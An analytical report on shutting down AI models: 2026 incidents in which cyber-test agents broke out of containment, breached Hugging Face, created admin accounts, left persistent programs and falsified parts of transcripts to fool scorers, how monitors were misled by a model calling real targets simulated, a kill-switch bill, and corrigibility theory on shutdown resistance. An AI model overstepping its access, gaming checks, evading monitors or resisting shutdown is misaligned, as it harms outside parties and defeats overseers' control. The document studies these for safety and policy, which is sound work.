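Many users were unhappy. On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* reports that it returned over the weekend behind a "legacy models" setting. According to OpenAI's release notes, it was back in the standard menu for all paying users on August 12.

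Paying customers had some leverage, since they could cancel. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the cancellations to the model's return in its headline, but it's hard to tell how many people cancelled or how much that mattered to OpenAI. The company said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that not continuing to offer the model had been "a miss" and that the strength of people's attachment surprised him (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*).

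Shortly before removing GPT-4o, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, as Willison's post recounts. OpenAI didn't withdraw the model for that reason, so the restoration doesn't show that a company would give in to protest after a safety shutdown. But a safety shutdown would create similar pressure. Hospitals and banks might complain, as well as people who missed a chatbot's tone, and the developer might be unable to publish the evidence justifying the shutdown.

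The second removal lasted, beginning with an announcement on January 29, 2026, that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026). By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day, and OpenAI had given newer models more of the personality people liked. Business customers could keep using it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Even after the retirement, OpenAI kept the model running and available through its API, as it had in August, so other companies could continue to build products on it.

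### What customers did without the model

The obvious replacement for Fable 5 was Opus 4.8, which was still running. Some products may have switched to it automatically. The State of AI, a website that compiles industry news, reports that sessions in progress failed and new requests went to a weaker model. On Netlify, requests to Fable 5 failed, so customers had to choose a replacement themselves.

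A company whose only fallback is another model from the same developer may lose both. At 10:03 p.m. on June 12, a little over an hour after the suspension notice, Anthropic reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8, according to IsDown's status log. Customers moving from Fable 5 might have overloaded it, but Anthropic gave no cause in the log, and Opus 4.8 had also had errors earlier that week. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports that errors affected several of the remaining Claude models at once on June 23, while Fable 5 was still offline.

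Using a second developer avoids that problem but takes more preparation. The same instructions can produce different results on a different model, and the second developer has to meet the same data-handling requirements. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check these requirements, along with their promises to their own customers, before rerouting work.

Greenberg Traurig's other advice was mostly about finding where the model was in use. The firm said companies needed to look for it inside sales software, coding tools and automated workflows, some of which might have switched to the newest model without anyone choosing it. It also suggested recording when access ended and what replaced the model, and checking whether any supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model. This is the customer's version of the inventory a developer needs for a shutdown, and it would be much easier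 to compile before an emergency than during one.

It is unclear how many companies followed this advice. In October, McEachran was still urging organisations to plan for a shutdown (*Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Contracts between AI developers and their business customers are mostly private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the terms changed after June.

The clearest change is in how much notice OpenAI gives. Users had no transition period in August 2025. After the protest, Altman promised "plenty of notice" of any future retirement, and GPT-4o users later got 15 days. In May 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3. These periods make planned retirements easier, but a developer can't give 90 days' notice of an emergency shutdown.

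Contracts can't guarantee access in an emergency. The State of AI notes that no business agreement could override the June order, whatever service level the customer had paid for. A customer could still negotiate for a refund, immediate notice of a suspension, or a substitute both sides have tested in advance.

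## Can a contained model be reliably shut down?

There is a simple argument that the operator of a contained model can always stop it. The model does nothing unless some machine is running it, and the operator controls every such machine. If the operator ends the model's processes on all of them, the model stops, however capable it is. The operator can do this without a court order or another company's help.

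The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it only shows that a stop is possible. An operator who wants to rely on it also needs four things to be true:

- The boundary is where the operator thinks it is.
- Someone notices a problem in time.
- Someone with the power to stop the model is willing to use it.
- Nothing that the model started continues outside.

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each published accounts of tests in which at least one of these turned out to be false.

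### The 2026 incidents

All the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, which give a model a practice target and measure whether it can break in. The testers had turned off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks, because they wanted to measure the most the models could do. In each case, models reached real systems whose owners were not involved in the test.

OpenAI's incident, the Hugging Face breach, grew out of a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on July 21 and published a technical report in August. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). AISI discovered its own case on July 28. According to its *Incident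 Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator believed | The agents had no direct internet access | The models had no internet access | The models had internet access, on purpose |
| Time before the operator knew | Nine days for the Hugging Face breach | About three months for the earliest case in the July report, seven for the fourth | Up to three days |
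| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security staff | Anthropic, searching old records | AISI's security staff |
| How the activity ended | Hugging Face contained it and many runs ended; OpenAI stopped later runs | The runs had already finished | AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| What remained | Stolen credentials, files on outside accounts, one overlooked version of the model | Malicious software that 15 outside computers had run | Malicious code and accounts on GitHub |

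### Where the boundary was

OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated", but it was never completely sealed, because an internal server supplied the software packages the agents needed. The agents reached the internet. They also found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

Anthropic's test environments had no boundary at all. An outside partner had built them, and Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. Neither company knew this until Anthropic searched its records. If an inspector had asked before then whether the environments were isolated, both companies could honestly have ticked "yes".

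Someone could have caught that mistake in a minute by trying to open a public web page from inside the environment. But OpenAI's environment would have passed the same check because it blocked direct requests. Finding its weakness would have required attacking the boundary with roughly the skill and persistence of the agents.

AISI left the internet connection open so that the models would have the tools a real attacker has. Strictly speaking, its models weren't contained, although AISI had isolated them from its own other systems and no agent tried to break into those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. An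 operator can therefore know exactly what outside access a model has and still misjudge what the model will do with it.

### How long it took to notice

According to The Decoder, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

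OpenAI's alert on July 19 was about its agents attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident.

By then the attack on Hugging Face was over. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. They don't know why so many runs ended that day. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so it can't have ended the runs deliberately in response.

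Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for much longer. The earliest of the three in its July report dates from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't detected anything. In its first search, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a break-in is unlikely in any single run, but the bad runs are hard to find, and a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect a few.

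That search missed the fourth incident, from January, because it left out some transcripts that turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other case of similar severity.

Claude is a reasonable tool for a search of that size, but an AI reviewer can accept a bad explanation. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later tried several newer monitors on the incidents. Its live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but a monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and the harm therefore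 wasn't real.

AISI's researchers saw the same pattern when they recreated their own test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated, and warned that such reasons could make monitoring harder. Network traffic records are less vulnerable to this problem because they don't depend on the model's explanation. Unusual data transfers alerted AISI's security staff through general monitoring that was not designed for watching tests.

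### Who was willing to stop

On June 27, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through the internal package server. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

The agents kept going, and by late on July 4 they had overloaded the server. OpenAI took the server offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses it had found. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet on July 8.

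The decision on June 27 looks bad in hindsight, but it is understandable. A model is supposed to attack computers in a cybersecurity test, so the staff had to tell misbehaviour from the assignment. Stopping that run might not have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began in July. OpenAI would also have had to work out what the messages meant and keep the tests closed until it had.

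Once staff decided to act, they stopped the tests quickly. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its review first found signs of internet access. Neither organisation had to cut off any customers, which probably made the decision easier than it would be for a popular product.

The models did not reliably restrain themselves. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A test should at least give a model a way to quit, but the operator can't count on the model to use it.

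### What was left afterwards

OpenAI's shutdown took ten days from the alert:

- July 19–20: OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and blocked the test from running again. Staff ended six programs that the models had started and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.
- July 23: Staff reported that they had shut down everything using the internal model's family and locked away the weights.
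- July 25: OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the model that had driven the attack, and for models derived from it.
- July 29: OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family, meaning a version of the weights saved during training.

All of this happened on machines OpenAI controlled. The last checkpoint received little traffic and may have been doing nothing harmful, but it stayed available for six days after staff reported that the family had been shut down.

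The traces agents left outside OpenAI's systems were harder for OpenAI to deal with. Agents had left a program on Hugging Face's servers that kept checking for new instructions, and shutting down the agents would not have removed it. They had also used other people's accounts on four other services, one of them for storing files. Hugging Face had to clean its own servers and replace its credentials.

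One of Anthropic's models published malicious software, and 15 outside computers ran it before the hosting site automatically removed it about an hour later. Anthropic did not know about this at the time. AISI's agents tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

Later agents can also use what earlier ones leave behind. On July 19, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and agents in later runs found and used them. If an operator shuts down one model without removing what it left behind, the next model in the same environment may start with the previous one's access.

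### What follows if containment holds, and if it fails

If containment holds, the operator can stop the model by ending its processes, without help from anyone outside. The model can damage the operator's own machines, but a delay does relatively little harm, so a developer could take until the next morning to decide whether to shut it down.

If containment fails, ending the processes still stops the copies on the operator's machines. This was true in these incidents because the agents were running on their testers' machines even when they acted elsewhere. But the operator can't undo what the model has done outside, and stopping anything it has started there depends on other people, who can intervene at points ranging from passwords to power supplies. If the weights had got out, the operator could no longer have relied on ending the processes to stop the model, because someone could have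 run it on machines the operator didn't control.

A developer's claim that it can shut down a contained model is therefore only as strong as its evidence that the boundary will hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is 95 percent sure the boundary will hold. Its shutdown procedure works 99.9 percent of the time if the boundary holds, and 30 percent of the time if it doesn't.

| | Chance that the shutdown fails |
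|---|---|
| As described | 3.6% |
| With a perfect procedure inside the boundary | 3.5% |
| With 99% confidence in the boundary | 0.8% |

Practising the shutdown would hardly help this developer, but testing the boundary would help a lot.

OpenAI's technical report recommends that organisations continually use their own AI agents to attack their defences, because several unrelated changes may open a gap in a boundary that was secure last month. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how, by October 1, AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing. Later that month, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI set the standard that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether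 they behave as expected". A claim that a model can be shut down should meet the same standard, although nobody can prove that a boundary will hold against a model more capable than any that has attacked it.

### Why the exclusion for testing matters

The emergency powers in the AI Kill Switch Act apply only to a "covered incident", a term that excludes anything that happens in structured testing. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds. Setting the exclusion aside, the Hugging Face breach compares with them like this:

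| Covered incident | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Interference with a lawful instruction to shut down | Probably not; OpenAI describes none |
| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Apparently not |
| Concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Arguably |
| Loss of control | Yes |

The evidence on concealment is mixed. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts to mislead the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

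Loss of control is a clearer match. The bill defines it as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and one of its examples is a model altering safety restrictions without authorisation. OpenAI's agents abandoned their assigned exercises to look for ways to cheat the scorer, and got around the network restrictions to do it. But the bill repeats the exclusion for testing in this definition, so the breach is probably excluded again.

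A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it, and the department can issue an emergency order only after determining that one has occurred. If the bill had been law in July and the exclusion had applied, OpenAI would have had no duty under it to report the breach, and the department could not have ordered the company to stop the agents. OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily two days after its alert, so the lack of a reporting duty might not have mattered in this case, but the exclusion would have made it easier for another company to keep a similar breach quiet.

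There is a good reason to exclude testing. Testers deliberately try to make models resist shutdown, hide abilities and break rules, so a test that provokes this behaviour has succeeded. Without the exclusion, a company might have to report thousands of such tests, and each one could expose it to an emergency order. The company could avoid this by testing less, or more gently. Wijk and colleagues similarly worried that their own investigation might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

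This reason only covers behaviour whose effects stay inside the test. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in ExploitGym, and its staff faced a real breach. The bill could exclude tests unless the model gains unauthorised access to a system whose owner has not agreed to be a target. Ordinary tests would stay excluded, and simply visiting a public web page would not count as a federal incident. This wording would cover OpenAI's breach and all four of Anthropic's incidents. AISI's case would need separate wording, because its most serious part was an attempt to deceive people into accepting malicious code.

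The present wording also makes an odd distinction between testing and training. OpenAI's published timeline shows that its agents first got unauthorised internet access in May, during training runs. Training isn't obviously a form of testing, so the same behaviour might count as a loss of control in May but be exempt in July.

### Models used only inside the developer

An internal research model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never intended to release the model, and only a few staff used it. One of Anthropic's four incidents also involved an internal research model. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI writes that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

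An internal model should be the easiest kind to shut down because it has no paying customers. When OpenAI stopped all training and inference for its research model on July 25, ChatGPT users were unaffected. But an internal model also lacks some of a product's safeguards. It has no customers to complain when it behaves strangely, and OpenAI's research models ran without the instructions and software that steer its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding those instructions and software made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside its task.

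The AI Kill Switch Act might cover the internal models of a company that also sells a powerful model, but it wouldn't cover a developer that kept its only powerful model for its own use. The exclusion for testing would matter less for ordinary internal work, such as an agent writing a covered company's software, because the agent isn't being tested. If it got out of control, the incident could count under the Act.

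The outside check on OpenAI's internal model was limited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They focused on the week up to July 13, and the terms of their investigation excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's response. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. But the period covered by the independent investigation ended six days before the alert that began the shutdown, so the investigators could not check whether OpenAI had found every copy by July 29.

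## Would a capable AI system accept being switched off?

OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers in July 2026, but OpenAI described no attempt by them to stop staff from shutting them down. A more capable system might try. Since at least 2008, long before any AI system could have done much to resist, researchers have studied whether such systems would accept being shut down. Most of this work uses mathematics to examine what a system would do if it pursued a goal consistently.

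### Why a system might avoid shutdown

The basic argument for expecting an AI system to resist being switched off is that it can't achieve its goal while it is off. The AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off before it reaches the kitchen, no coffee arrives. A robot that ranks its plans by how likely they are to produce coffee will therefore rank a plan that disables the switch above an otherwise identical plan that doesn't. The argument doesn't assume that the robot fears death or has a survival instinct.

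Omohundro gave an early and influential version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He used "drives" to mean tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Self-preservation is one of them, because staying on helps with almost any goal, including a harmless one. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, since different final goals lead to the same intermediate goal.

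In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out a gap in the argument. A system may have several goals, and self-preservation can help with one while conflicting with another. If the coffee robot also aims to do what its owner asks, disabling the switch works against that goal. Whether it disables the switch then depends on how much weight each goal has, which the general argument doesn't specify.

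Some researchers have tried to fill the gap with theorems. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, and showed that in some unfamiliar situations most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad rejects this assumption, arguing that someone who has learned not to steal will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one, and that current models also apply general concepts such as theft to new cases, though imperfectly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, because how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values is weak evidence of how it will behave with the values it has.

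I think of the argument as showing a pressure towards avoiding shutdown, whose strength depends on what else the system has learned.

 In tests, some recent models have avoided shutdown in artificial settings, although clearer instructions reduced the behaviour and sometimes eliminated it.

### Corrigibility, and why simple fixes fail

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether designers could remove the incentive to resist altogether. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum, a corrigible system:

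- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive them;
- repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The paper then considers a system with a shutdown button and sets five requirements for its utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes. The formula must give the system a reason to shut down when someone presses the button. It must not give the system a reason to prevent or cause the press. Any new agents the system builds must obey the button too. Otherwise, the system should do its normal job as well as it can.

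Soares and colleagues found no formula that meets all five requirements. The obvious formula adds a reward for shutting down on request. Suppose a system expects 10 points from finishing its task and 4 from shutting down, with an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Its expected score is 7. Disabling the button would raise that to 10, so the system gains by disabling it if doing so loses it fewer than 3 points.

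A reward of 15 creates the opposite problem, because the system does better if someone presses the button. If it can't press the button itself, it might do something harmful to get people to press it. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the system's prospects change. If it wins a lottery and expects 50 points from continuing, it again has a reason to disable the button.

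Another simple fix is to penalise deception and tampering, but the system would still gain by changing what its programmers believe. It would therefore have reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

They also examine a more sophisticated method called utility indifference, based on work by their co-author Stuart Armstrong. It adjusts the shutdown reward automatically. When someone presses the button, the system receives:

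> shutdown score + (expected task score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if someone does)

On average, the two shutdown scores cancel out, leaving the score the system would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The system can't gain by changing the chance of a press, so it won't give up anything to change it.

This has two awkward consequences, the first of which concerns anything the system builds. If it writes the control software for heavy machinery, for example, it won't make even the slightest sacrifice to ensure the machinery obeys the shutdown button, because the adjustment compensates it for any lower shutdown score.

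The second is that the system acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points to it on heads and nothing on tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected task score if nobody presses it would be 10. The system builds the arm because it would then receive 10 on average even when the coin lands tails. A more powerful system with this formula might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever it lost.

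The paper uses toy models and doesn't propose attaching such a button to a real machine. Its results are still a useful warning about shutdown clauses, because each formula meets some of the requirements but fails others that a hurried drafter might leave out.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes a different approach by making the system uncertain about what people want. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human. It is considering an action, but only the human knows how good or bad that action would be for them. The robot can act immediately, which bypasses the off switch, or switch itself off, or defer by announcing its plan and letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

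Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. The robot's own goal therefore gives it a reason to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the robot assigns to the action being good or harmful, if the human always judges correctly. A robot that is certain about the action's value does equally well whether or not it defers to such a human.

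If the human makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. Deferring remains the best option until *e* reaches about 0.43. Beyond that, the robot does best by switching itself off, which is inconvenient but safe. Errors matter less in the paper's own model, where humans err mostly when little is at stake.

A more confident robot behaves differently. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.95 and the bad one 0.05, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. Deference stops paying once *e* exceeds about 0.095, and the robot then does best by acting without permission. The tolerance for human error shrinks further as confidence rises:

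| Robot's probability that the action is good | Human error rate at which it stops deferring | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | Acts |
| 0.99 | 2% | Acts |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | Acts |

Acting without permission is sometimes right. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch. The danger comes from unjustified confidence. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one is worth −20, and switching off is worth 0. The robot believes its action is good with probability 0.95, but the true probability is 0.6, and the human errs 10 percent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 8.45, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth −2 and deferring 4.6, so the robot's overconfidence leads it to bypass the off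 switch when deferring would be much better.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stresses the fine balance between too much certainty and too little. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where the human reasons imperfectly, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone, but the second example shows that it isn't sufficient.

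The game also leaves out other sources of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with such sources might disable its switch, consult them, and only then decide whether to act.

Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty because programmers can make a mistake in how the system learns what people want. I think this objection is more serious.

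Their example is a system that maximises people's internal satisfaction. Its programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The system is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist being turned off, because that would end the drugging. More evidence wouldn't fix this, because the system uses it only to learn how to satisfy people, not whether satisfaction is the right goal.

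### Thornley's shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for a safeguard that would work even if a system had learned the wrong goals. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

His first theorem covers agents that plan at least one step ahead, have consistent preferences, and are indifferent to whether they have tampered with the button. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which it stays on, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down.

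A second theorem shows how hard it is to avoid having one preference or the other. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the runs, and so may have a reason to tamper with the button.

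A third theorem shows that more patient agents are willing to give up more to control the shutdown button, though patience also makes them more useful. In Thornley's example, an agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 later would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering those 101.

Developers could train an agent not to tamper with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this would give enough assurance, because there are many ways to tamper. An agent could block the button, build a decoy, make threats or offer misleading arguments. Training against a list of these methods might make the agent averse to tampering in general, or only to the methods on the list, and developers can't yet reliably tell which.

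Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would happily eat something off the ground, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that gives some weight to human wishes should treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that continuing is dangerous. This resembles the reasoning in the off-switch game, and it assumes that training has given the agent at least some concern for those wishes. Thorstad thinks that assumption is modest, since an agent that is far from perfectly obedient can still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

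### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley proposes solving this by training agents that can't rank every pair of outcomes. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), the agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is the agent's whole sequence of situations and actions, roughly its life. The agent can prefer a long life with more money in its user's bank account to an equally long life with less. But it has no preference between a long life and a short one, however much more money the user has in one of them.

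"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone picks randomly between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint choc chip, but always takes mint choc chip over plain mint. No set of scores can represent these choices, because if pistachio and mint scored the same and mint choc chip scored higher than mint, mint choc chip would also score higher than pistachio. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

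The practical aim is an agent that won't pay to change when it shuts down. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the example of a model drafting a speech for a mayor:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend effort on changing the odds | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

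An agent that maximises its expected score would change the odds. An agent of Thornley's kind compares only outcomes of equal length. Changing the odds would lower its score by a point in both columns, so it would not change them. In theory, this would be true even if its goal were harmful.

To train such agents, developers reduce the reward each time an agent repeats a length it has already chosen. They also prevent the agent from remembering its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths and its best policy is to choose at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried this on very simple agents that collected coins on a small grid, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*.

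Cullen and colleagues extended the method to more capable grid agents and two small language models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion weights. On questions like the one about the mayor's speech, training reduced the average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 62 to 30 percent in Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent in Llama. Paying was the most likely answer on more than half of the questions before training and on 1 percent or fewer afterwards.

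These results are encouraging for a method that takes so few resources, but a 23 or 30 percent chance is far too high for a safeguard. The models were answering multiple-choice questions and had no actual switch to interfere with. In an earlier experiment, a smaller model's rate of choosing to influence a human overseer fell from 91 to 47 percent. Llama also generalized too broadly, becoming less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length.

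Thorstad mainly criticizes the loss in performance. An agent that could collect a thousand more coins by pressing a button to extend its run still picks the run's length at random. The training paper's measure of usefulness misses this loss because it compares the agent only with the best possible result for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this. Thornley argues that such agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but the team has not yet tested this.

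Another worry is that the agents might not keep their incomplete preferences. Philosophers have described series of trades in which an agent with such preferences ends up paying for something it could have had for free. An agent that noticed this might complete its preferences to protect itself, and would then have a preference about shutdown. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this loss by making a plan and sticking to it. A more practical concern is that instilling this indifference reliably may be as hard as instilling good goals, which would make it a poor backup. Thornley expects it to be easier because a developer can measure the length of a run exactly, but often has to use judgement to decide whether an agent has manipulated someone.

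*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, proposes giving a system the goal of shutting itself down, so that it would turn itself off if it escaped human control. Soares and colleagues had pointed out the danger that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem isn't so serious. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the off-switch game's uncertainty with incomplete preferences.

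### How developers train for acceptance now

AI companies mostly use a less formal method. They write down how a model should behave, then train the model on that text or on examples based on it.

In its constitution, a published statement of how its Claude models should act and why, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, including people's ability to shut it down. Claude may object to a decision, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or try to escape to prevent it. One reason is that training might have given Claude mistaken values without Claude or anyone else noticing. In 2015, Soares and colleagues wanted a system that somehow understood that it might be flawed, but said that nobody was close to formalising one. Anthropic is trying to instil a similar understanding in Claude by describing it in plain English.

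In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on older Claude models. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well reduced misbehaviour in quite different situations. Training directly on cases like those in a test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This is the pattern Thornley feared, but the experiments concerned misbehaviour in general, not shutdown in particular.

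Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If training instilled this ranking in the coffee robot, it would settle the conflict between goals that Thorstad describes. There is no evidence yet on whether training would instil it. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that Microsoft had not used the draft in training, and that it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

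If a rule required companies to train models to accept shutdown, a company could comply by adding a sentence to such a code. A better rule would require test results from situations that the training didn't cover. It would also have to specify whose orders the model should accept, since a model that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. The agent that shut itself down and handed over its privileges because someone had changed a display name accepted shutdown too readily.

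### Stopping a system with and without its help

Telling an agent to stop works only if the model cooperates. An operator can also end the processes that run the agent, which works regardless of what the model has learned, as long as the shutdown mechanism is independent of the model.

Cooperation is still valuable, because the agent may have information that nobody else has. A coding agent halfway through moving a company's records could finish its current step, list the servers it has rented and tell its sub-agents to stop. An abrupt stop would prevent all of this. A sensible design might give the agent 60 seconds to hand over its work, then end its processes whether or not it has finished.

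Even an agent that accepts shutdown can leave things it has set up running, so training a model to accept shutdown doesn't remove the need to find those things and switch them off.

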